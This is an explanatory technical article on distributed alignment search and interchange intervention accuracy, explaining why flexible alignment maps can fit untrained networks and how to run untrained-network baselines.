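# Untrained-network and shuffled-variable baselines for distributed interchange interventions

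## How distributed interchange interventions are run and scored

A distributed interchange intervention tests whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the matching part from a run on a second input, and checks whether the output changes the way the algorithm predicts. The intervention is called "distributed" because the swapped part can be a pattern spread over many neurons. A training procedure finds which part to swap.

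Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the experiment and that training procedure, which they named distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Interpretability researchers still use DAS. In 2026, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* applied it to how language models keep track of people's pronouns, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* applied it to how Llama, Meta's family of language models, reasons about cyclic concepts.

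### The claim, and why correct outputs do not settle it

The claim under test has the form "this network implements this algorithm". Suppose the network does the hierarchical equality task, a test of relational reasoning with a long history in developmental and cognitive psychology. The input is four objects, and the right answer is

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4),$$

so True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if exactly one does. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. Geiger and colleagues considered three algorithms for it:

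- *Both equality relations*: work out whether x1 = x2, work out whether x3 = x4, then compare the two results.
- *Left equality relation*: work out only whether x1 = x2, and get the answer from that and the raw x3 and x4 in a single step.
- *Identity of first argument*: copy x1 into an intermediate variable and leave all the work to the last step.

All three are correct on every input, so a network's 100% accuracy is equally good evidence for each of them and for any other correct algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that connects the inputs directly to the output, with nothing in between, can represent any input-output behaviour. It criticises LIME, a popular explanation method, on the same grounds. LIME fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input, so two networks that behave identically get the same explanation even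 if their internal computations have nothing in common.

The three algorithms differ in their intermediate variables, so the test has to target those variables. Under the criterion in *PLOT* (2026), a network realises a variable only if interventions on that variable have matching interventions at some site inside the network.

### Swapping a variable in the algorithm

To make "intervention on a variable" precise, researchers write the algorithm as a causal model. This is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, plus a mechanism for each variable, meaning a function that computes its value from the values of others. For *both equality relations* there are four inputs X1 to X4, two intermediate variables Y1 and Y2, and an output Z:

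$$Y_1 = [X_1 = X_2], \qquad Y_2 = [X_3 = X_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2].$$

An intermediate quantity like Y1 is a high-level variable. Intervening on it means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value and recomputing everything downstream. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter modifies the algorithm's run on one input, the base, by fixing the variable at the value it takes on a second input, the source. The algorithm's resulting output is the counterfactual label.

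Geiger and colleagues (2025) work through a case in which the objects are shapes.

| | Input | Y1 | Y2 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base with Y2 from the source | | True | True | **True** |

The counterfactual label is True, although the algorithm answers False on both the base and the source. The pair is a demanding test because a network will answer False if it ignores the swap or if the experimenter has overwritten its whole state with the source's. To answer True, the network has to combine the first half of one run with the second half of the other.

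The two algorithms agree on every ordinary input but can predict different labels under the same intervention. Suppose the base stays the same and the source starts (square, square). Under *left equality relation*, the swapped variable is whether the first two shapes match, which is True in both runs, so the label stays False. Under *identity of first argument*, the swapped variable is the first shape itself. The base's first pair becomes square and pentagon, which no longer match. The second pair doesn't match either, so the label flips to True.

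### Swapping a variable in the network

To run the experiment on the network, the experimenter first guesses where the network represents the variable. They run the network on the source input and record the hidden state (the vector of activations at some layer). Then they run it on the base input, replace the relevant part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from the source, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

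This is easy when the network was built to implement the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues (2025) set the weights of a small network by hand so that four of the eight neurons in the first hidden layer carry Y1 and the other four carry Y2. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 base-source pairs for swapping each single variable and 531,441 triples for swapping both variables from two sources. The network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them.

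Trained networks are rarely so tidy, and a two-neuron example from the original DAS paper shows how little it takes to break the neuron-by-neuron version. The task is logical AND on inputs coded 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ$$

and outputs True when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. For the input (1, 1) the sum is 1.88, and for every other input it is at most 1.28, so the network never makes a mistake. The hypothesised algorithm stores the first input in V1, the second in V2, and returns "V1 and V2". Suppose V1 lives in neuron h1. Take (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source. Setting V1 to True in the algorithm gives the label True. In the network, h1 takes its source value of 0.60, h2 keeps its base value of 0.94, the sum is 1.54, and the output is False. The network fails the test with perfect accuracy on the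 task.

The earlier failure came from the choice of coordinates, not from the hypothesis. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees makes its first coordinate exactly x1 and its second exactly x2. If the experimenter swaps the first coordinate and then rotates forward again, the hidden state becomes (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88, and the output is True, as the algorithm predicts. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that swapping individual neurons assumes a variable sits in a particular set of neurons, while networks often spread it across overlapping directions.

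The function that re-expresses the hidden state in new coordinates is the alignment map, written φ. It has to be invertible, because the network's later layers only accept hidden states in the original coordinates. Write h for the base's hidden state, h_s for the source's, and S for the set of new coordinates assigned to the variable. The distributed interchange intervention replaces h with

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}(z), \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} \varphi(h_s)_i & i \in S \\ \varphi(h)_i & i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

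The experimenter converts the base and source states to the new coordinates, copies the variable's coordinates (the set S) from source to base, converts the edited base state back, and continues the forward pass. The number of coordinates in S is the intervention size. To swap two variables at once, the experimenter gives each its own set of coordinates and its own source.

When φ is an orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), the formula simplifies. Let P be the projection that keeps the coordinates in S and zeroes the rest. Then

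$$h' = h + R^\top P R\,(h_s - h).$$

The swap subtracts the base hidden state from the source hidden state, projects the difference onto a chosen subspace, and adds the result to the base. The search is therefore only for the right subspace.

### Training the map and computing the score

In the AND example, one can read the right rotation directly from the weights, but for a real network DAS finds it by gradient descent.

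1. Fix a layer of the network, an algorithm, and an intervention size.
2. Sample many combinations of a base and one or more sources. For each, choose which variables to swap, and run the algorithm to get the counterfactual label y.
3. Perform the matching swap in the network with the current φ, and read off the probability that the network gives to y.
4. Adjust φ to raise that probability. The network's weights stay frozen throughout.

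The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the N sampled interventions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p\big(y^{(n)} \mid h'^{(n)}\big),$$

where p is the output distribution of the frozen network when its later layers start from the swapped state h′.

The sampling in step 2 needs some care because two random vectors are practically never equal, so a naive sample would contain almost only unequal pairs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) reran the hierarchical equality experiments with several kinds of map and drew inputs so that each of the two equalities holds half the time. For *both equality relations*, it swapped Y1 alone in a third of the interventions, Y2 alone in a third, and both in the rest. It used 1,280,000 interventions for training and 10,000 for testing.

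The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's top answer is the counterfactual label:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{y'}\, p\big(y' \mid h'^{(m)}\big) = y^{(m)}\Big],$$

normally over M interventions that played no part in training. If every source is the same as its base, the swap does nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. With two equally common labels, guessing scores 50%. An IIA of 100% on all possible interventions would mean that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at that layer. Below that, Geiger and colleagues treat the number as a degree of approximation.

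Their results on a trained network are an example of a positive finding. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons, reached 100% accuracy, and was tested on object vectors that were not in its training data. With an orthogonal map and an intervention size of 8, the IIAs were as follows.

| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
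| Left equality relation | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of first argument | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The usual interpretation is that the first layer computes the two equalities and stores them in separate subspaces, and that they are no longer separately available by the third layer. Swapping whole neurons would not have revealed this. The best alignment that a brute-force search over groups of neurons found scored 0.60 in layer 1, and the neuron-aligned map closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73.

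Gradient descent almost certainly missed a better alignment than the one that scored 0.90 in the second row. If a rotation separates Y1 from Y2 well enough to score 1.00 on *both equality relations*, then using it to swap Y1 alone should score about 1.00 on *left equality relation* too, because the counterfactual labels are identical. A low IIA can therefore result from a poor search.

Reporting conventions, by contrast, tend to raise scores. Geiger and colleagues computed the figures in the table on the training interventions and reported the best of three random seeds. Overfitting is probably negligible here, because they fit a 16-by-16 rotation to 640,000 interventions, but it would not be for a more powerful map. Sutter and colleagues score on held-out interventions and plot both the mean and the maximum over ten seeds.

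The experimenter picks the layer and the intervention size by hand rather than learning them by gradient descent. In practice, this means running DAS many times over a grid and looking for high scores.

### Three families of map

Everything so far leaves open what kind of function φ may be. Sutter and colleagues compare three families in increasing order of flexibility.

**Identity maps** leave the hidden state unchanged, φ(h) = h, so a variable has to occupy whole neurons. There is nothing to train, so the experimenter searches for the best neurons instead. Sutter and colleagues search greedily, adding one neuron per variable at a time and choosing whichever lowers the loss most, up to a maximum intervention size.

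**Orthogonal maps** multiply the hidden state by an orthogonal matrix. The original DAS uses this kind of map and rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their hidden states. Other closely related linear maps are common. *Arithmetic in the Wild* learns only the few directions that the variable occupies, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible matrix.

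**Reversible residual networks** (RevNets) are non-linear. Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, designed them for image classification, to save memory during training: since each layer's activations can be reconstructed exactly from the next layer's, there is no need to store them. That same property makes a RevNet usable as an alignment map. Each layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

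$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a'),$$

where F and G are small neural networks. To undo the layer, compute b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). F and G themselves do not have to be invertible, so they can be as complicated as one likes. Two numbers set the flexibility of the whole map: its depth (how many such layers it stacks) and its width (the hidden size of F and G). For the 16-neuron network Sutter and colleagues mostly used depth 10 and width 16, and for language models a width of 64 and depths of up to 8.

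The theory behind DAS allows a RevNet in place of a rotation. The formal definition of causal abstraction, the relation that holds when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network, requires a map under which interventions on the two correspond, but the map need not be linear. Geiger and colleagues noted in the original DAS paper that any invertible and differentiable transformation would work, though implementing one efficiently is difficult. In 2025 they argued that a theory of interpretability should not assume the linear representation hypothesis, citing work on simple recurrent networks whose "onion" representations no rotation can separate. Linearity in DAS is therefore an assumption about how networks store information, and a researcher who doubts it has good reason to use a more expressive map.

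### A task for language models

Hierarchical equality is a toy. For something closer to real use, Sutter and colleagues took the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a language model has to complete a sentence with the right name. One of their examples is:

> Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to

The correct continuation is "Juana". The text introduces two people, one of them then gives something, and the model must name the other. The possible answers are the first tokens of the two names (a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads and writes), so random guessing also scores 50% here.

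The hypothesised algorithm, ABAB-ABBA, has a single intermediate variable that records whether the sentence has the pattern ABAB or ABBA, where A is the first name and B the second. The algorithm outputs B for an ABAB sentence ("A and B … A gave it to") and A for an ABBA sentence ("A and B … B gave it to"). The mango sentence is ABBA. If it is the base and any ABAB sentence is the source, the intervention sets the variable to ABAB and keeps the base's names, so the counterfactual label is "Kristi". The source's names don't affect the label, since the intervention should transfer only one bit about word order.

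The networks were models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a suite of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The intervention size was half the hidden dimension, which is large for a one-bit variable. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models had learned the task.

### What a high score leaves open

Step 4 of the training procedure makes a high IIA ambiguous. The labels that train φ are the algorithm's outputs, and gradient descent changes φ until the frozen network produces them. A high IIA can therefore mean that the network already had the variable and φ found it, or that φ learned to turn pairs of hidden states into whatever state makes the later layers give the right answer, with the network contributing little beyond a copy of its input. Testing on held-out interventions does not separate these explanations, because a map that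 has learned the algorithm will pass there too. A deep RevNet has far more capacity to learn the algorithm than a rotation does. Sutter and colleagues got above 80% IIA on hierarchical equality from networks with random weights. They also prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some alignment map fits the algorithm to the network.

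## Why a flexible alignment map can fit an untrained network

Sutter and colleagues prove their theorem by building the alignment map piece by piece. With one small exception, the same construction works on an untrained network.

### What Theorem 1 assumes

Theorem 1 holds for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions. It states that some invertible map makes every swap in the network match the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The swaps in question are the kind DAS uses: they insert only values that the network takes on some input, possibly an input whose run another such swap has already modified. The theorem does not require the map to be linear, smooth or simple. The assumptions are:

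1. **Countable inputs.** One can list all possible inputs, even if the list never ends. Text qualifies, and so do digital images. Vectors of real numbers, as in hierarchical equality, do not, although a computer's finite precision makes the list finite in practice.
2. **Injectivity.** At every layer, different inputs give different hidden states.
3. **Surjectivity onto answers.** At every layer and for every possible answer, some hidden state makes the later layers rank that answer strictly first. No input has to produce that hidden state.
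4. **Enough room.** The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that respects which variable depends on which, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. **Competence.** The network solves the task.

The third assumption can fail. If a language model's hidden state has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, the model may be unable to rank some tokens first, whatever the hidden state. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies a stronger property, surjectivity, which means that a network can produce every output vector. It proves this block by block, because a chain of surjective blocks is surjective. But it notes that no architecture is surjective for all weights. For example, an attention layer whose value matrix is zero outputs only zeros. Theorem 1 needs much less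 than surjectivity, especially for tasks with two possible answers.

### The construction

The proof goes through the network layer by layer, starting at the input. The map leaves the hidden state unchanged at layers that hold none of the algorithm's variables, and the proof constructs the map in four steps at layers that do.

**Each hidden state gets a code.** Only countably many hidden states can occur at the layer, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give each hidden state its own number in *every* new coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the hidden state and, by the second assumption, the input. The variable's coordinate therefore trivially contains the variable, because one can look up the input from the number and run the algorithm on it. Geiger and colleagues point out that an alignment breaks down if two inputs produce the same value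 in a variable's coordinates but the algorithm gives the variable different values. This can't happen with unique codes.

The swap puts the source's code in the variable's coordinate and leaves the base's code in the others. No input produces this vector, because a real input's coordinates all encode that one input. But the vector identifies both the base and the source, which is enough to work out the counterfactual label.

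So far the map is defined only on hidden states that inputs produce, so its inverse is still undefined on mixed vectors. We can extend the inverse by assigning each mixed vector an unused hidden state from which the later layers give the counterfactual label. There are always enough such states. Because the network is continuous, if the later layers rank an answer strictly first from one hidden state, they also do so from every hidden state close enough to it. Each answer therefore has uncountably many hidden states, and there are only countably many mixed vectors.

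The map must also be defined on the hidden states that never come up. It can send these states anywhere as long as it stays invertible, and it can leave most of them unchanged.

If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the spare coordinate carries the information forward, and the next layer's map reads it from there. The construction never uses any connection between the variable and what the network computes. The network only has to give different inputs different hidden states and have some hidden state that produces each answer.

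### Sixteen pairs

The following case is an illustration and does not come from the paper. The input is two bits, x1 and x2, and the right answer is True if they are equal. The hypothesised algorithm copies x1 into a variable V and then compares V with x2. The network has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.5\,x_1, \qquad h_2 = 0.5\,x_2,$$

and its later layers answer True if h1 is below 1 and False otherwise. Since h1 never exceeds 0.5, the network answers True to everything and gets two of the four inputs right. It still satisfies the second and third assumptions: the four hidden states are all different, and there are hidden states that would give False, though no input reaches them.

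Number the inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 from 1 to 4, and let the map send the hidden state of input *i* to the code (*i*, *i*). The first coordinate belongs to V and the second to everything else. A swap with base *i* and source *j* gives (*j*, *i*). The counterfactual label is True when the source's first bit equals the base's second bit:

| Base | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
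| 00 | **True** | True | False | False |
| 01 | False | **False** | True | True |
| 10 | True | True | **False** | False |
| 11 | False | False | True | **True** |

Bold marks the pairs in which the base and the source are the same input. The other 12 pairs are mixed, and the map can produce the correct output for all of them. Base 00 with source 10 gives (3, 1), and the correct output is False, so the inverse map can send (3, 1) to the hidden state (5, 0). Base 01 with source 10 gives (3, 2), and the correct output is True, so the inverse map can send (3, 2) to (0, 7). Ten more choices of this kind cover the remaining mixed pairs.

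In the bold cells, the inverse map's output is fixed. For example, the vector (2, 2) is the code of input 01, so the inverse map has to return the hidden state that 01 produced, and the network wrongly answers True. It is also wrong on 10, but right on 00 and 11. The interventions therefore give the right answer on all 12 mixed pairs and on 14 of the 16 pairs overall (87.5%), although the network does no better than chance on the task.

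### Why failing the task hardly matters

This explains how Sutter and colleagues could also fit algorithms to untrained networks that cannot solve the task, even though Theorem 1 assumes that the network solves it.

The proof uses the fifth assumption at the start, to guarantee that the network agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes. Sutter and colleagues need this guarantee because the definition of abstraction includes the case of no intervention, where a network that gets the task wrong disagrees with the algorithm. The steps that place mixed vectors don't use the assumption. So even without it, there is still a map that gets every swap between different inputs right, at least when all the variables are in one layer, although the paper does not draw this conclusion.

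The remaining pairs are the ones with base equal to source. On these pairs the swap does nothing, so IIA equals ordinary accuracy on the task, as Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*. No amount of flexibility changes this. In general, if there are *n* inputs, all *n*² pairs are equally likely and the network's accuracy is *a*, the best map scores

$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1 - \frac{1-a}{n}.$$

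For four inputs and 50% accuracy, this gives the 87.5% above, and for a thousand inputs it gives 99.95%. When the experimenter draws inputs as random vectors, the base and source almost never coincide, so the network's failure doesn't show up in the test set.

Even a linear method can give IIA well above accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which scaled DAS up to the language model Alpaca, includes a test on 1,000 examples that the model gets wrong, so task accuracy is zero by design. IIA dropped but stayed far above zero, and the paper suggests that the model uses its usual mechanism on these examples and narrowly misses the right output. That may be true of a trained model, but on a task with two answers, IIA can also be above zero when the swap has no effect. If the model is wrong on the base, its unchanged output counts as a success whenever the counterfactual label differs from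 the base's ordinary label.

The toy case also shows that the codes encode more than the variable V. Inputs 00 and 01 both have V = 0, so swapping V between them changes nothing in the algorithm and should change nothing in a network that stores only V in the swapped coordinate. With the codes, however, swapping that coordinate from 00 into 01 corrects the network's wrong answer.

Suppose instead that the first coordinate held only the value of V. Every swap that keeps V's value would then return the network's original answer, and the best possible score in the toy case would fall from 14 to 12 out of 16. In general, if a share *q* of the swaps leaves the variable's value unchanged, and the network's accuracy on the bases of those swaps is *a*, the best possible score is 1 − *q*(1 − *a*). This bound is an inference from the construction, not a published result. It suggests a quick check,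 separately scoring the swaps that keep the variable's value. If IIA on them is higher than the network's accuracy on the same bases, the map is transferring something other than the variable.

### Random weights do not erase the input

The second assumption, injectivity, might seem the most likely to fail with random weights. Common components such as the ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, discard information, and no training has adjusted the network to preserve it.

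This worry is unfounded for transformers. By Theorem 2 of the same paper, if the weights are drawn independently from continuous distributions, then with probability one no two inputs share a hidden state at any layer. A collision would require an exact coincidence. Suppose two hidden states differ at some token position, and both pass through a transformer block, which adds to each state a vector computed from that state. If the two added vectors are equal, the states stay different. If the added vectors differ, the states collide only if the difference between the vectors exactly cancels the difference between the states. This requires one particular weight in the block's last matrix to equal a number determined by the two states and the other weights. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equaling any given number. There are only countably many pairs of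 texts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

This result covers the hidden states at all token positions together, but many experiments on language models swap the state at a single position. Sutter and colleagues only conjectured that injectivity also holds there. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for the last token, both at initialisation and after any finite number of gradient descent steps. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different states. Billions of comparisons on six language models found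 no two prompts with the same state.

These proofs assume real-valued arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues list quantisation (rounding weights or activations to a few levels) among the ways to create collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) has a similar layer-by-layer result, but its guarantee does not cover low-precision training updates. There is no proof for the small network in the hierarchical equality task. Sutter and colleagues instead ran 1,280,000 random inputs through the trained network, ten times with different seeds, and found no two identical hidden states.

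A random transformer's hidden state determines the input sentence, so a powerful enough alignment map can compute from it whether the sentence has the pattern ABAB or ABBA, even though the transformer has not computed this.

### What an orthogonal map cannot do

The construction depends on being able to send each mixed vector wherever it is needed. An orthogonal map has no such freedom. With M = RᵀPR, the projection onto the variable's subspace, the formula for the swapped state becomes

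$$h' = (I - M)\,h + M\,h_s.$$

Once the experimenter has fixed the subspace, this equation determines every mixed state. Choosing a subspace of *k* dimensions out of *d* takes *k*(*d* − *k*) numbers, which is 64 for the 16-neuron network with an intervention size of 8. The same 64 numbers must work for more than a million interventions.

In the toy case, the only free parameter is the angle of a line in the plane. Whatever the angle, no swap pushes h1 above 0.75, so the network always outputs True and scores 8 out of 16, which is chance. Dropping the orthogonality requirement raises the score slightly. If the variable's coordinate is h1 + 1.5·h2 and the other coordinate is h2, h1 reaches 1.25 after a swap when the source is 11 and the base's second bit is 0. The network then outputs False on two pairs, both correctly, and scores 10 out of 16.

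What the linear map did there was to read information from one direction and write it into another. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, study this mechanism in general. Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. It has a direction *s* in its hidden state that steers the verb towards "are" or "is". Now add a neuron that records the subject's gender as −1 or +1 and has no outgoing connections, and let *u* be its direction. Gender has no effect on the verb in this model. But suppose the experimenter swaps along the diagonal between the two directions, *w* = (*u* + *s*)/√2. The state then moves along *s* by

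$$\tfrac12\big[\,u\cdot(h_s-h) + s\cdot(h_s-h)\,\big].$$

If the base has a masculine subject and the source has a feminine one, the first term alone pushes the state one unit along *s*. If that shift is large enough to change the verb, the swap makes gender appear to control number. The paper finds such features in pretrained models, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

Extending this to untrained networks is a fairly direct inference, because a wide random network tends to have both a direction that steers the output and one that separates the inputs by the variable. The steering direction only has to change the output, and such directions exist if the later layers can give both answers. A separating direction is easy to find when the hidden state is wide. If *n* hidden states are linearly independent, which is typical of a random non-linear network with at least *n*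 neurons, then for *any* yes/no labelling of them some direction separates the yeses from the noes. With more inputs than neurons, the separation becomes imperfect but is still enough to beat chance.

The search also has more free parameters in a wider network. With 512 neurons and an intervention size of 256, the subspace has 65,536 free parameters.

A linear map is still limited because the base and the source contribute separate terms to h′ that simply add. In *both equality relations*, for example, the label after a swap of Y1 should be True when the source's Y1 equals the base's Y2. If only a linear readout follows the layer, its score is a number that depends on the base plus a number that depends on the source, and the answer is True if the sum passes a threshold. Two bases, one with Y2 true and one with Y2 false, and two sources, one with Y1 true and one with Y1 false, give four combinations.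 The two that should score above the threshold have the same total as the two that should score below it. So at least one of the four is wrong, and no linear map can score above 75% on a balanced set of such swaps. Non-linear layers after the swap can raise that ceiling by combining the two values in the frozen network, whereas a RevNet can combine them in the map.

### A map that exists and a map that training finds

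Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable map exists. The map in the proof is a lookup table over every possible input, and building it requires complete knowledge of the network. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent on a RevNet of a given size will find a similar map, and sometimes it does not.

The clearest failure is *identity of first argument*, the algorithm that copies x1 into a variable. The trained network seems to meet the theorem's conditions closely enough for a map to exist, yet IIA stayed around 50% even with a RevNet. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on the training interventions. The RevNet fitted over 99% of them when there were 1,000, but never more than 55% with the usual 1,280,000. They attribute this to the RevNet lacking the capacity for such a complicated function.

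Distances between hidden states support that explanation. For this algorithm, the map must distinguish inputs that have different x1 but the same two equality values. In the third layer, the closest hidden states for such inputs were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest states with different equality values were about 0.015 apart, roughly 45 times as far. The network gives different inputs different hidden states, as the theorem requires, but the states this map has to separate are very close together.

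Optimisation can also fail for practical reasons. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on the untrained 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the loss plateaued between roughly 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, so stopping at 5,000 steps would have given a poor fit. For their two smallest models, they needed 64-bit arithmetic and a higher learning rate to reach convergence. When they repeated the experiment on 410-million-parameter models trained from five different seeds, they found no alignment for one model that had learned the task, which they attributed to limited tuning.

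The experiments also show generalisation that the theorem does not guarantee. A lookup table fails on any input missing from it, but maps fitted to untrained networks score highly on held-out interventions, and in hierarchical equality the held-out inputs are fresh random vectors. The map must therefore have learned something that carries over to new inputs, and the obvious candidate is the equality function itself. Sutter and colleagues leave open what makes their maps generalise. The generalisation can be narrow. In the indirect object task, a map fitted to an untrained Pythia model works on new sentences but fails on new names.

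## The untrained-network baseline

If a map can reach 80% IIA on an untrained network, a score of 95% on a trained one is hard to interpret. The most direct remedy is to repeat the whole alignment search on an untrained network and compare the two scores. The untrained network's score must come from the architecture, the data and the map.

### Running the comparison

1. Build a network with the same architecture as the trained one, give it random weights, and confirm that it does the task at chance.
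2. Reuse the same base-source pairs. The counterfactual labels come from the algorithm alone, so they are the same for both networks.
3. Train a new alignment map on the random network, with the same family of map, intervention size, number of training interventions and stopping rule.
4. Repeat this over the same layers, intervention sizes and seeds, and choose which score to report in the same way.
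5. Report both scores, ideally with several random networks.

The experimenter has to search for a new map on the random network. Reusing the trained network's map would probably give a score near chance, because the two networks' hidden states are unrelated, and that score would not show what a search can find in a random network.

The number of training steps can change the baseline substantially. Sutter and colleagues trained each of their Pythia maps for about 7,800 steps, and the loss on the untrained 31-million-parameter model dropped suddenly more than three quarters of the way through the run. IIA also stayed low for a long time and then jumped. An experimenter who trained the map on the random network for half as many steps would have reported a low baseline, which would have made the trained network look special.

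Copying the settings from the trained network to the random one can also be unfair. The maps for the two smallest Pythia models, for example, needed a learning rate ten times higher than the others. If the experimenter tunes the learning rate only on the trained network, the baseline may be low just because the optimisation failed on the random one. It is better to put the same effort into tuning for each network than to use the same settings for both.

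Choosing the best of many runs inflates a score even when there is no real effect. For the 16-neuron network, Geiger and colleagues tried three layers, three intervention sizes and three seeds, or 27 runs per algorithm. If the scores of 27 runs varied around the same average with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best one would typically be about 4 points above that average. The random network should therefore get the same 27 runs. Researchers should compare a layer chosen in advance with the same layer of the random network, and a layer chosen by search with the random network's best layer.

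Running the baseline roughly doubles the compute, which is usually manageable. Sutter and colleagues' Pythia experiments took about 30 hours in total on a single A100 GPU, including tuning.

### Rotations on random networks

The original DAS paper includes an untrained baseline. Geiger and colleagues froze randomly initialised networks that got 50% of the hierarchical equality examples right, and trained a rotation on each. They kept the input at 16 dimensions (four objects with four dimensions each) and varied the width of the hidden layer, expecting wider layers to contain more random structure for DAS to search through.

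Distributed alignment search (DAS) could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

This supports the paper's main result. The trained network that scored 1.00 in layer 1 had only 16 neurons, and a rotation learned on a random network of that size scores about chance. Almost all of the 50-point gap between chance and 1.00 must therefore come from training.

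Geiger and colleagues also took the experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. I think the data support a narrower general claim about rotations, that they cannot do this when there is little structure to search. With enough width they can do part of it, as one would expect from the number of free parameters in a wide layer.

Geiger and colleagues did not report this baseline for the paper's other experiment, where it would have been more informative. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9 for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. BERT's hidden state has 768 dimensions and the intervention size was 256, so the choice of subspace has 131,072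 free parameters. They trained the rotation on 10,000 interventions, and the 1.00 is the score on those same interventions. Running DAS on a randomly initialized BERT would have shown how much of that score a rotation can produce without anything the network learned in training.

### Flexible maps on random networks

Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with RevNets. They trained the 16-neuron network for two epochs, about 2,000 gradient steps, and fitted separate maps to snapshots taken during training. They swapped activations at layer 1 with an intervention size of 8 and plotted the best of five seeds. On the randomly initialized network, the most flexible RevNet scored above 80% on *both equality relations*. Simpler maps started lower and caught up as the network learned the task.

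Random networks were easier to align at later layers, while the trained network, when aligned with a rotation, was easier to align at earlier ones. Sutter and colleagues don't explain the pattern in random networks, but a likely reason is that only a linear readout follows the third layer. A map at that layer can produce either answer by moving the hidden state across one flat boundary, while the effect of a map at layer 1 has to pass through two more random layers.

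Maps achieved some alignment with *identity of first argument* during the first half of the network's training, mostly in layer 3, but this alignment disappeared in the second half. Judged by IIA alone, the half-trained network implements this algorithm better than the fully trained one. Early in training, the network has probably not yet given such similar representations to inputs with the same two equality values, so a map can still distinguish different first objects.

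### The distributive law task

The second task that Sutter and colleagues used for small networks has six objects instead of four. The right answer is

$$\big([x_1 = x_2] \wedge [x_3 = x_4]\big) \vee \big([x_3 = x_4] \wedge [x_5 = x_6]\big).$$

By the distributive law of logic, this equals

$$[x_3 = x_4] \wedge \big([x_1 = x_2] \vee [x_5 = x_6]\big),$$

and each way of writing it gives an algorithm. *And-Or-And* has two intermediate variables, one for each bracket in the first formula. *And-Or* has one variable for whether x3 = x4 and another for whether at least one of the other two pairs matches. The network had three hidden layers of 24 neurons and solved the task perfectly after training. Sutter and colleagues sampled the interventions so that half of them change the algorithm's answer, which means that a swap with no effect on the trained network scores 50%.

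Untrained networks often scored above 0.8 when the map was a RevNet. Once the networks were trained, RevNet maps scored almost perfectly on both algorithms in nearly every setting, so they could not help to choose between the algorithms. Orthogonal maps did favour And-Or, and their score on And-Or-And fell towards 0.5 in the later layers.

In snapshots taken during training, IIA on And-Or-And with linear maps rose in the last two layers early on and then fell, while IIA with RevNets stayed near-perfect. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may first implement And-Or-And in a simple code that a linear map can find, and later move to a non-linear one. If they are right, a low IIA with a linear map on the finished network doesn't rule the algorithm out.

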